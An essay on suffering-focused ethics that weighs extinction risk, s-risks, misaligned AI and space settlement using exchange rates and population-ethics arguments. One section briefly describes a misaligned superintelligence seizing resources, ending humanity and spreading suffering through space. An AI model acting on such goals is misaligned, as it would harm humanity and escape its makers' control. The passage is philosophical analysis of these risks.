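# Whether AI risk reduction and global stability are priorities for suffering-focused ethics

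## Suffering-focused and total utilitarian views, and the question that divides them

Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering or make it the only aim. Philosophers often contrast these views with total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, counting everyone who ever exists. In everyday cases the two mostly agree, since both recommend relieving pain. They disagree about the long-term future, which could hold vastly more beings than have lived so far, many of them happy and some not.

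A total utilitarian who expects happiness to predominate has a powerful reason to prevent human extinction, because it would forfeit all future happiness. Someone who counts only suffering seems to lack this reason, since nobody suffers if nobody exists. Yet a number of people with suffering-focused views work on the risks of advanced AI, a field that developed largely around the fear of human extinction. The clearest example is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research organisation. Its mission statement, *About us*, gives reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus and worst-case risks from advanced AI as the problem to address. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its researchers mainly study how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation where powerful AI systems interact, and that it hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. The researchers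 also work with people who hold other values, and the center's *2025 Plans* states that many promising technical measures involve working through the wider AI safety community, the leading AI companies and the AI safety institutes.

The puzzle depends on assuming both that suffering-focused views give weight only to suffering and that a disaster with AI would leave an empty universe. Many of these views also give weight to other things, and the second assumption is doubtful.

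### The range of suffering-focused views

Knutsson and Vinding (2024) point out in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that no sharp line separates suffering-focused views from others, since the priority of suffering comes in degrees. If H is the total happiness in an outcome and S is the total suffering, a total utilitarian ranks outcomes by H − S.

Strong negative utilitarianism drops H. In the version Knutsson and Vinding describe, an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller total of negative well-being. People who hold this view can still accept that happiness exists. The philosopher David Pearce, for instance, accepts this and denies only that anyone has a duty to create more happiness.

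Weak negative utilitarianism keeps H but gives it less weight than S. In its simplest form, it ranks outcomes by H − kS, where k is greater than 1. The exchange rate k is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering.

Other philosophers hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, a view that no finite k can express. Knutsson and Vinding tentatively read the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius this way. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) find the same intuition in the widespread belief that no number of minor pains adds up to something worse than torture. They suggest that this intuition may contribute to absolute moral bans on torture.

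An example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which Knutsson and Vinding quote, shows how these views differ. Someone can either create a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache, or create nothing. A total utilitarian would create the world, and so would a weak negative utilitarian, unless k is enormous. A person who thinks that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation would also create it, since a toothache is not extreme. The strong negative utilitarian must create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. If the toothache is replaced with years of torture, the total utilitarian would still create the world, but the person who thinks extreme suffering is beyond compensation would refuse.

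Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody can create worlds to specification, that real attempts to produce large happy populations would carry serious risks and use effort that could have relieved extreme suffering, and that rival theories arguably have worse implications in cases this abstract. The first two points limit what Hurka's example shows about practice but do not resolve the theoretical objection. Their positive case rests largely on the claim that a person in agony has a complaint against those who could have helped, while a happy person who was never created does not exist to have one. A total utilitarian can grant this and still hold that the missing happy life is a loss of value. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, and Knutsson and Vinding themselves say that intuitions and individual judgement play a large role in moral philosophy.

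They also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, though their case does not depend on it. If so, the best a life can be is free of flaws. Sotala and Gloor describe a related idea in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, that happiness is the absence of suffering. If nothing has positive value for its own sake, H is always zero, and even the total utilitarian's formula ranks outcomes by suffering alone.

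Many suffering-focused views are not forms of utilitarianism. Some combine a leading duty to minimise suffering with other duties and rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. In a 1979 dissertation, Ragnar Ohlsson proposed an absolute norm that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die, suffer unbearably or be degraded as a result. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can place a similar emphasis on suffering if they give the worst off enough priority.

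This variety matters for the standard objection to strong negative utilitarianism, which also lies behind the puzzle about humanity's future. The theory seems to imply that it would be right to painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth if someone could. Critics conclude that the theory is false, because doing so would be wrong. Knutsson and Vinding answer that suffering-focused views with rules or rights against killing escape the objection. They add that total utilitarianism faces a version at least as bad, since it could in principle require killing everyone, even painfully, for the sake of greater happiness afterwards. That is a fair point against switching to total utilitarianism because of this objection, but it doesn't defend strong negative utilitarianism itself.

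Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that views with a very strong priority for suffering are less likely to count early human extinction as bad. Total utilitarianism does not guarantee that survival is good either. Greaves notes that some writers think early extinction would be an improvement by total utilitarian standards, because of what humans do to other species. The two kinds of view differ on how much suffering a future can contain and still be worth bringing about.

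### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, for example because an engineered pathogen kills everyone. Greaves adds the word "premature" because humanity will eventually die out anyway. She also points out that replacement by intelligent, sentient successors need not be a loss.

Existential risk is the broader risk that most of the future's potential value is permanently lost, through extinction or otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, and his definition covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of Greaves's examples, humanity survives a nuclear war, but a much smaller population is left living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns.

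In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected to Bostrom's definition because it covers both a dead universe and a universe full of misery. They defined an "s-risk", short for suffering risk, as a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale that is large relative to all the future suffering we expect and could influence. A year later, Sotala and Gloor instead required severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. If the future will contain enormous suffering in any case, an event could meet the second definition and still be too small to meet the first.

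An s-risk need not be an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. In this invented example, the unhappy beings vastly outnumber everyone alive today, but there is only one for every ten billion happy ones, so nearly all of the future's potential value survives. The categories also overlap, as four imagined futures show.

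| Imagined future | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | S-risk realised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen kills every human being | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear war leaves survivors at subsistence level for good | No | Yes | No |
| 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones | No | No | Yes |
| AI kills humanity, then fills space with suffering machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Usage varies. The wiki entry *Risks of astronomical suffering*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, classifies s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original wording. This classification fits the last row of the table but not the third.

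Sotala and Gloor also grade bad futures by the balance of happy and unhappy lives. In the mildest grade, only a fraction of beings suffer terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In the next, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In the gravest, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones across all generations combined. Counting lives is a simplification, since a utilitarian would also consider how intense the happiness and suffering were. Sotala and Gloor expect a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, to avoid the gravest outcome under all circumstances but possibly to accept the other two in exchange for greater happiness. Many people with suffering-focused views would refuse that exchange.

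### Misaligned AI and artificial sentience

Misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Developers train modern systems on examples and reward signals rather than writing out their goals line by line, so the goal a system learns may match their intention during training but diverge from it elsewhere. The standard example is a "paperclip maximiser", a system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but it is a serious worry in a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. More matter and energy would help with almost any goal, so a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to take resources from humans and then, as Althaus and Gloor argue in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, to spread through space. It could end humanity and remain active afterwards, and its activities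 might involve suffering.

Artificial sentience is the capacity of a computer-based system to have experiences, including suffering. There is no agreed test for it, and philosophers dispute whether it is possible. Those who think it is possible usually argue that experience depends on the brain's processes, not its material, so a program that carried out the same processes as a brain in pain might also be in pain. Sentience is distinct from intelligence, since a system might plan superbly and feel nothing. The issue is important in debates about the future because the number of artificial minds could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, assuming they run on computers, and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If computers cannot suffer, most of the potential suffering disappears from the calculation,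 along with most of the happiness, and the main concern becomes the spread of biological life to other planets.

A few writers produced most of the early work connecting these ideas. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, expanded through 2013), Tomasik judged that space settlement was more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it, and urged people who shared his aims to bargain with its supporters for safeguards. Althaus and Gloor (2016) distinguished s-risks from existential risks and presented reducing s-risks as a neglected priority for many value systems. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued in an academic journal that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, and that superintelligence could either cause or prevent them. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor discussed practical priorities across biological,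 nuclear and AI risks. He distinguished "downside-focused" views, which in practice recommend mainly making bad futures less likely, from "upside-focused" ones, which recommend mainly making very good futures more likely. These works rely on argument and personal estimates, not measurements.

### Extinction, misaligned AI and disruption as separate questions

A total utilitarian who is optimistic about the future will usually think it is good to prevent human extinction, misaligned AI, and disruption (war, catastrophe or institutional collapse that humanity survives). Someone with a suffering-focused view may reach a different answer for each, because each involves comparing different futures.

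If people stop a pathogen that would kill everyone, humanity continues and may one day settle space, bringing both happiness and suffering. If they fail, probably nobody from Earth will ever settle space. With misaligned AI, space may be settled whether or not people prevent it, so the comparison is between the suffering humans would cause or prevent and the suffering the AI system would cause. With disruption, humanity survives either way, and what matters is whether the society that emerges is more or less careful with powerful technology than the present one.

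Brian Tomasik has partly changed his view on whether suffering-focused ethics supports preventing catastrophes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he argued that even a pure negative utilitarian might want to prevent them. He reasoned that disasters make war more likely, war pushes governments to race for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), and a race leaves less room for caution and compromise. In July 2015 he added a note that partly withdrew this, citing an estimate of probabilities rather than a new moral view. He now thought some catastrophes, such as malicious uses of biotechnology, had a real chance of killing everyone rather than only causing mayhem, so he stopped supporting efforts to reduce extinction risks from sources other than AI. He called AI "a very different matter"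 because he thought most such systems would spread suffering through space, just as most human-controlled civilisations would.

Few practical projects affect only one of these outcomes. Work against engineered pandemics reduces the chance of extinction and also the chance of a disaster that leaves survivors. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median respondent put the probability of an engineered pandemic that kills more than a million people at 30%, and of one that causes extinction at 2%. Althaus and Gloor suggest that greater global stability would plausibly improve both humanity's chance of survival and the quality of the future if it survives. They are less sure about disaster shelters, which may make survival more likely but could lead to a worse future if the people who rebuild have worse values and fiercer arms races than people do now.

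## Working out how a view ranks possible futures

To apply a moral view to the long-term future, a person needs to know how much weight the view gives to happiness and suffering, which futures are likely, and which of them people can influence. Gloor's distinction between downside-focused and upside-focused views depends on all three. A total utilitarian counts as upside-focused if very good futures are easier to bring about than very bad ones are to prevent. If the evidence changed, the same person could become downside-focused without changing their values.

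These labels group together people who disagree about a great deal. Someone who cares only about suffering and someone who merely gives it extra weight may both be downside-focused. Gloor defends the grouping on practical grounds, because he thinks most moral views end up favouring either long-term projects that help humanity survive and reach its full potential or ones that make terrible outcomes less likely.

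### Distances between imagined futures

Gloor compares four imagined futures of equal length. In "business as usual", Earth remains the only place with suffering, and poverty, disease, factory farming and the early deaths of most wild animals continue. In "astronomical suffering", space settlement produces a vast population with little or no happiness, in which 90% suffer at medium intensity and 10% suffer strongly or unbearably. "Small paradise" is an Earth without suffering, where everyone is happier than anyone can be today. "Astronomical paradise" extends these conditions across many galaxies.

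Almost every view ranks astronomical suffering last and astronomical paradise first or joint first, so the order alone is not very informative. The differences in value between futures matter more, because the most valuable projects shift probability between the futures that differ most. The table below gives each future an invented amount of happiness and suffering, where one unit is the amount of suffering in business as usual. It includes a "flawed paradise", Gloor's name for a mostly happy future in which about 1% of beings live in constant misery. The large paradises contain more happiness than astronomical suffering contains suffering, because their inhabitants are as happy as technology allows, while most beings in the astronomical suffering future suffer only moderately.

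| Imagined future | Happiness | Suffering | Value to a total utilitarian | Value at an exchange rate of 100 | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −100,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Business as usual | 1 | 1 | 0 | −99 | −1 |
| Small paradise | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Flawed paradise | 9,900,000 | 100,000 | 9,800,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
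| Astronomical paradise | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0 |

For the total utilitarian, these invented amounts make the gap between business as usual and astronomical paradise ten times the gap between astronomical suffering and business as usual. The two gaps are equal at an exchange rate of about 10. At a rate of 100, avoiding astronomical suffering matters about ten times as much as reaching astronomical paradise. If only suffering counts, the two paradises are equally good. Gloor notes that someone with this view might even prefer the small one in practice, since expanding it would carry risks.

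The views differ most on the flawed paradise. A total utilitarian considers it nearly as good as astronomical paradise. At a rate of 100, it is slightly bad, and much closer to business as usual than to astronomical suffering. If only suffering counts, it is a tenth of the way to astronomical suffering.

Comparing these distances assumes that someone could move the same amount of probability across each gap. Gloor gives another example to explain why downside-focused people should usually try to prevent terrible futures instead of creating ideal ones. Suppose that business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% chance. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. Another would make astronomical suffering one percentage point less likely and business as usual one point more likely.

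Let B be the suffering in business as usual, and suppose astronomical suffering contains a million times as much, another invented ratio. The paradise project prevents 0.1 × B of expected suffering. The other project prevents 0.01 × (1,000,000B − B), or about 10,000B, which is 100,000 times as much. The ranking would be the same for any ratio above 11.

The probabilities could also be much lower. With a ratio of a million, eliminating a one-in-ten-million chance of astronomical suffering would prevent as much expected suffering as the paradise project. But the example assumes that people know how to reduce the probability of astronomical suffering. If they don't, the size of the ratio is no reason to choose the project of reducing it.

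### Exchange rates

In a simple version of the flawed paradise, 99% of people are happy and 1% are miserable, at equal intensity. For every 100 people, happiness (H) is 99 and suffering (S) is 1. The future's value is H − kS, where k is the exchange rate. At a rate of 1, the value is 98 out of a maximum of 100, so the future is very good. At a rate of 100, the value is −1, so it is slightly bad. The future is worth creating only if the miserable share is below 1/(k + 1), which is half the population at a rate of 1, one person in 101 at a rate of 100, and one in 1,001 at a rate of 1,000.

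Population size multiplies a future's value without changing whether that value is positive or negative. At a rate of 100, making this population a trillion times larger makes the future a trillion times worse. A total utilitarian would consider the same expansion an enormous improvement.

Nobody knows what share of future beings will be miserable. Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, therefore suggests comparing one's exchange rate with the expected ratio of good to bad in the future. The future's expected value is positive if that ratio is higher than the exchange rate. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 has reason to favour humanity's survival if they expect 1,000 times as much good as bad, but has more reason to reduce s-risks or otherwise improve the future's quality if they expect only ten times as much. Althaus calls this reasoning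 simplistic because it leaves out how tractable and neglected each kind of work is.

People can estimate their exchange rate with a question that Althaus proposes. Suppose a new world would contain X people in a kind and intelligent civilisation without involuntary suffering, and another 100 people in extreme suffering. What is the smallest X for which you would create this world? Dividing the answer by 100 gives a rough exchange rate, so an answer of 10,000 implies a rate of 100. A person who would refuse however large X is has no finite rate.

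How much happiness would outweigh a given amount of suffering depends on the kinds of happiness and suffering involved. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. No single exchange rate describes both choices. Althaus proposed a survey of about thirty such dilemmas to find out whether people who give high answers to some also give high answers to others. If they don't, a general exchange rate is much less useful. Even if they do, their answers may reflect the wording of the questions or a failure to grasp large numbers. Althaus still thinks using a rough rate often distorts a decision less than guessing the whole decision.

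Gloor estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as roughly 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He also gives a more cautious figure of 1,000. He thinks that at lower ratios, the result depends more on the details of the view. The threshold is his personal judgement and depends on how good he expects the future to be, so a more optimistic person would set it higher.

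The threshold is also hard to apply because it compares extremes, and presumably nobody has experienced the best possible happiness or the worst possible suffering. Many people feel that the worst pains they know are far stronger than the greatest pleasures. Gloor considers an evolutionary explanation. Animals that could give themselves limitless pleasure would neglect survival, so natural selection would have worked against that ability. Selection against the ability to give themselves limitless pain would have been weaker, since few animals would use it. If this is right, future technology might produce pleasures that match the worst pains, and people who base their exchange rate on present experience may have set it too high. Others think that creating happiness, however intense, would still lack the urgency of relieving agony.

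Some philosophers reject any exchange rate between pleasure and pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes the philosopher Clark Wolf as accepting that pleasure has intrinsic value but denying that it can cancel out pain.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

An exchange rate expresses a priority for suffering but does not justify it. One of the main arguments for that priority is that total utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius discussed in 2003. It is a harsher version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any large population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In Arrhenius's version, the larger population also includes a vast number of people whose lives consist of suffering.

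Suppose one world contains 10 billion perfectly happy people with a welfare of 100 each, for a total of 1 trillion. Another contains 100 billion people in agony at −100 each and 12 trillion people with barely good lives at 1 each. Its total is −10 trillion plus 12 trillion, or 2 trillion. A total utilitarian must prefer the second world, even though it has ten people in agony for every person in the first.

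The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni treats this as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. Under the Perfection Dominance Principle he proposes, a world where everyone has arbitrarily great well-being and nobody experiences anything bad is no worse than any world containing arbitrarily many beings who experience only arbitrarily great suffering. This holds no matter who else lives in the second world. He thinks replacing the barely good lives with large amounts of beauty, knowledge or justice would not change this either.

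A higher exchange rate does not avoid the problem. At a rate of 100, the second world is still better if it has a little over 1,001 trillion barely good lives instead of 12 trillion. If the Perfection Dominance Principle is correct, it supports the stronger view that no amount of happiness can compensate for some kinds of suffering.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives that stronger view from two other premises. One is that a large enough number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that enough lives that fall even slightly short of being worth living can outweigh any number of happy ones. Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

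Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand barely bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand barely bad ones, and ten billion no worse than ten trillion. The same reasoning applies to any number of tortured lives and any figure in place of the thousand, so the supposition contradicts Mogensen's first premise. A single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of barely bad ones. Since enough barely bad lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, one tortured life can too.

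Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to support human extinction. People who want to avoid the conclusion could accept that enough barely bad lives are worse than billions of lives in agony. They could also hold that some human lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Giving up the assumption that we can compare any two populations helps less, because a version of the conclusion still follows, with a large number of tortured lives in place of one.

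Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child. People often cite it to defend the idea that happiness cannot compensate for torture, but Mogensen doubts that it supports this idea. He thinks readers object mainly to what the citizens do to the child, and his own reaction changes if he imagines that the child is in a distant country and that only an attempt to rescue her would threaten the city's happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his reaction to a similar case persists even when nobody uses the victim's suffering to benefit others.

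### Objections to the asymmetry

Critics suspect these intuitions come from scope neglect, the tendency to respond to very large numbers much as we do to smaller ones. We can imagine one person in agony fairly well, but not a trillion happy lives, so we may undervalue the happiness. DiGiovanni accepts that this gives some reason for doubt but thinks other biases favour happiness. Evolution would have selected for creatures who thought life worth living regardless of how much they suffered. Many of the pleasures people accept pain for also relieve or distract from other suffering, so their apparent value may be partly instrumental. People may also reject bleak views because they seem ungrateful or are unpleasant to believe. These explanations give both sides reason to be less confident, but they don't show which intuitions are correct.

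Hurka's toothache example raises the pinprick problem for views on which happiness cannot outweigh even trivial suffering. Defenders who say that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation avoid this problem, but they then need a threshold. If the threshold is the worst possible torture, their view favours inflicting enormous amounts of slightly milder agony to save one person from a moment of suffering above the threshold. If it is as low as a broken hip, the view becomes hard to distinguish from one on which only suffering counts. Some defenders suggest that the happiness needed to compensate for suffering grows without limit as suffering approaches the threshold. This removes the sudden jump in how much happiness is needed, but agony just above the threshold still outweighs any amount of agony just below it.

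Risk poses a further difficulty. Standard decision theory assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who think that nothing can compensate for torture reject this assumption when C involves torture. They would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture in exchange for any amount of happiness. Almost every large decision changes the probability of torture slightly, so on this view those tiny changes would determine nearly every choice, and happiness would hardly ever affect one. Mogensen cites Michael Huemer's argument that such theories cannot handle risk without absurd results, and other philosophers' attempts to adapt the theories. Some defenders of the view accept its implications and say that any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering takes priority.

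A finite exchange rate avoids the problem with risk but still implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius has also proved that several principles of population ethics, each hard to deny on its own, cannot all be true, so every view in this area has some implausible implication. DiGiovanni concludes that people should be very uncertain between total utilitarianism and suffering-focused views. This is a more modest claim than saying that the asymmetry is correct.

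### How pessimism affects symmetric views

Even at an exchange rate of 1, a person may have more reason to prevent bad futures than to promote good ones. Suppose one project would raise the chance of the table's astronomical paradise by one in a million, and another would lower the chance of astronomical suffering by one in ten thousand, with business as usual as the alternative in both cases. With these invented figures, the total utilitarian expects to gain 10 units from the first project and 100 from the second. Gloor says that even classical utilitarianism would become downside-focused if we had reason to expect a very negative future and efforts to create vast happiness were very unlikely to work. He does not think we are in that situation, and he thinks people who value happiness and suffering about equally are right, by their own standards, to be optimistic about the future.

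Gloor's concern about the future comes partly from history. Competition, failures of coordination, hatred, indifference, war and sadism have all caused suffering on a large scale, and each could do so again with more powerful technology. The risks add up even if each scenario is unlikely. He also suggests that the severity of catastrophes may follow a power law, in which a few extreme events cause most of the harm. If so, the absence of a third world war is weak evidence that the long-term risk is low.

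Gloor estimates that space settlement is about 40 times less likely to lead to a near-ideal future than to one with much less happiness. If those are the only two possible outcomes of settlement, the near-ideal future has a chance of about 2.4%. His own intuition is closer to 100 times, but he moved to 40 to allow for more optimistic views. He argues that astronomical suffering could come about in many more ways than astronomical paradise, that competitive pressures are hard to overcome, and that humans have a poor record of arranging things wisely even when it would serve their interests.

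He also lists evidence that might raise his estimate of the chance of some kind of utopia to as much as 10%, such as a country eliminating poverty without serious side effects, many countries banning factory farming, and leading powers reaching a major agreement on climate change or AI. These are sensible signs that humanity can solve large problems, but they do not provide a way to calculate either 40% or 10%. Most of the less happy futures would also be far better than astronomical suffering, which Gloor considers very rare, so their number alone is not enough to make a symmetric view downside-focused.

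DiGiovanni offers a more general argument, that suffering is easier to produce than value. Many people think a good world needs several things together, such as happiness, freedom, knowledge, meaningful relationships and contact with reality. Intense pain is bad even when none of them is present. Thomas Hurka, for example, thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, while a world of intense pain would be far worse than nothing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a good future requires five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, and any one of five independent failures, each also with a 50% chance, would cause serious suffering. There would then be about a 3% chance of meeting all five conditions and about a 97% chance of at least one failure.

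Althaus also observes that there may be many more futures that almost everyone would consider terrible than futures that almost everyone would consider excellent. If so, people with different values may find it easier to agree on what to prevent than on what to build.

This argument has less force for a total utilitarian who values only happiness, since pleasure may be as simple to produce as pain. It also treats the conditions for a good future as a matter of chance, although people deliberately try to achieve what they value and seldom aim for suffering. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects how good a world is to depend mostly on how much effort goes into making it good, and he thinks altruistic values will have much more influence in future. Such effort could considerably raise the 3% chance of a good future in the invented example. Even at 3%, a good future would need only about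 31 times as much value as a bad one contains disvalue for the two to balance in expectation. If future civilisations became very efficient at producing happiness, a ratio that large would not be surprising.

Many arguments for preventing extinction assume that the long-term future has positive value on average. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may be significantly or even completely ignorant about whether it does. *Supplement the basic case for better futures* relies on this assumption when it approximates the expected value of the future as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, multiplied by the expected value of the future if we do. It concludes that improving the future's quality is about as important as improving our chances of reaching it. But if the expected value given survival is negative, any increase in the chance of survival makes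 the total worse, even for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

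## Judging the effect of preventing human extinction

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the total utilitarian argument for preventing extinction in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argues that, with very advanced technology, the part of the universe humanity could reach would support a vast population of happy people, so each year of delay in settling it means a year without those lives.

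Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should care more about safety than about developing technology quickly, because a delay loses a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. If settled space could support happy lives for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as an extra one-percentage-point risk of losing everything. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

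His figure covers every kind of existential risk. Among extinction risks, the argument applies most directly to those that don't involve AI, such as an engineered pathogen or an asteroid, because they would leave nobody from Earth able to settle space for a very long time, if ever.

### Why a suffering-focused view can reverse the conclusion

Humans could cause suffering on a cosmic scale only by settling space. Extinction would prevent that suffering, as well as the happiness that settlement could bring.

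The invented amounts in the earlier table show how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 10% chance of settling space and creating the flawed paradise, where about 1% of beings live in constant misery, and otherwise carries on as it does now. A total utilitarian values survival at about 980,000 units. Someone who counts only suffering expects about 10,000 units of it if humanity survives and roughly one unit, mostly the suffering of wild animals, if humanity goes extinct. Someone who uses an exchange rate of 100 also values survival at about −10,000 units.

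Suffering-focused writers who find this reasoning persuasive still reject any attempt to cause extinction, for reasons that include cooperation with others and uncertainty about ethics. Their practical question is whether to spend time and money preventing it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, defend work to prevent human extinction to people with a wide range of values. They expect that future agents will often want what people today would want after careful reflection, or something quite unrelated, but seldom the exact opposite. Most suffering would therefore be a by-product of other aims. They conclude that space settlement by humanity's descendants has negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things.

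Suffering can be enormous even when it is only a by-product. Nobody invented factory farming to hurt animals, for example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that future agents might create "sentient tools", such as digital minds designed for particular tasks, that far outnumber the agents themselves. They think even a little concern for these minds could prevent most of their suffering, because owners could avoid it without losing much productivity. DiGiovanni replies that the powerful have often treated the powerless badly for minor convenience. He also expects lasting civilisations to favour the spread of life, since cultures that discourage reproduction tend to die out. Even well-meaning descendants might then create a great deal of suffering along with the happiness.

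If only suffering counts, vast future happiness does nothing to offset future suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have other replies that do not depend on the value of happiness, concerning suffering that would exist without humans and that humans might prevent. They also consider the value of letting wiser descendants decide whether to settle space, but judge it fairly small.

### Wild animals after human extinction

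A pathogen that killed every human would leave most other animals alive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use Tomasik's estimates, in which there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders, for every human. Many small species produce huge numbers of offspring, most of which soon die, often painfully. Nobody knows whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, or how much an insect can feel.

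If wild animals suffer on balance, human survival may reduce their suffering. So far, humans have affected them mainly by destroying habitat, which shrinks their populations, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to continue as the human population grows. Later generations might also use biotechnology to improve the lives of the remaining animals. David Pearce, who accepts negative utilitarianism, argues that only humans or their successors could phase out cruelty in nature. DiGiovanni rejects the overall suffering-focused case for preventing extinction, but considers the effect on wild animals one of the strongest points in its favour.

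He doubts that humans would do this by default. It would take a large, coordinated effort, conservationists would resist it, and governments want wild habitats to store carbon. Even many ethical vegans oppose intervening in nature.

Humans might also spread wildlife by making other planets habitable, or simulate ecosystems in enough detail that the simulated animals suffer. DiGiovanni supposes there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths. The expected addition is then one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering, as much as humans could prevent by ending all such suffering here. They would probably fall short of that, so their survival would be expected to add more wild-animal suffering than it prevents. This result depends heavily on the assumed probability. If it were ten times lower, humans would only need to end a tenth of the wild-animal suffering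 on Earth to offset the expected addition.

Counting animals makes the sign of the effect uncertain for total utilitarians too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like the present one settles space and takes animals with it. The expected value is positive if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human has a millionth of a human's weight under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. The model also relies on several low-confidence assumptions, and changing them could reverse the sign.

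### Settlement by another species

If humans died out, another species might evolve on Earth and eventually settle space, or aliens might settle the region that humans would have reached. DiGiovanni gives a condition under which preventing extinction would still be better for someone who thinks human settlement would be bad. If humans survive and settle space, the harm is D. If they die out, and there is a chance p that others settle space and that their settlement would be x times as bad, the expected harm is pxD. Survival is less harmful only if pxD is greater than D, which means that x must be greater than 1/p.

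If the chance that another species from Earth would settle space were 10%, for example, its settlement would have to be more than 10 times as bad as ours. At 50%, it would have to be more than twice as bad, and at 80%, more than 1.25 times as bad.

A late start makes the condition harder to meet. A new species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions. By then, less of the universe would be within reach. If, to use another invented figure, latecomers could settle only half as much space as humans, then with a 10% chance of settlement, each region they settled would have to be more than 20 times as bad to meet the condition.

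There is little evidence about either number. Some explanations of why we have seen no aliens imply that intelligent life is extremely rare, while some models of expanding civilisations imply that others will eventually fill the space we leave empty. As for x, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the values we would hold after reflection probably depend in part on human culture and brain structure, so our descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some degree, to animals. But they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. Other intelligent species may also develop impartial compassion if it grows out of cooperation and reasoning. If it depends on accidents of culture instead, humans may be unusual in having it, but they could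 also lose it.

The same facts can give very different values of x on different moral views. Suppose that 1% of people would be miserable in a human settlement and 2% in another species' settlement, that everyone else would be happy, and that the two populations are the same size. If only suffering counts, the other species' settlement is twice as bad. At an exchange rate of 100, it is 102 times as bad, because every 100 people have a combined value of −102 there and −1 in the human settlement. With a 10% chance of replacement, someone with an exchange rate of 100 should prefer human survival, but someone who counts only suffering should do so only if more than 10% of the other population would be miserable.

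The difference is so large because human settlement is close to neutral at an exchange rate of 100. If the miserable shares were 5% and 10% instead, the values would be −405 and −910, and the second settlement would be only about 2.2 times as bad. The prospect of replacement is therefore a much stronger reason to prevent extinction for people who think human settlement would be slightly bad than for those who think it would be terrible.

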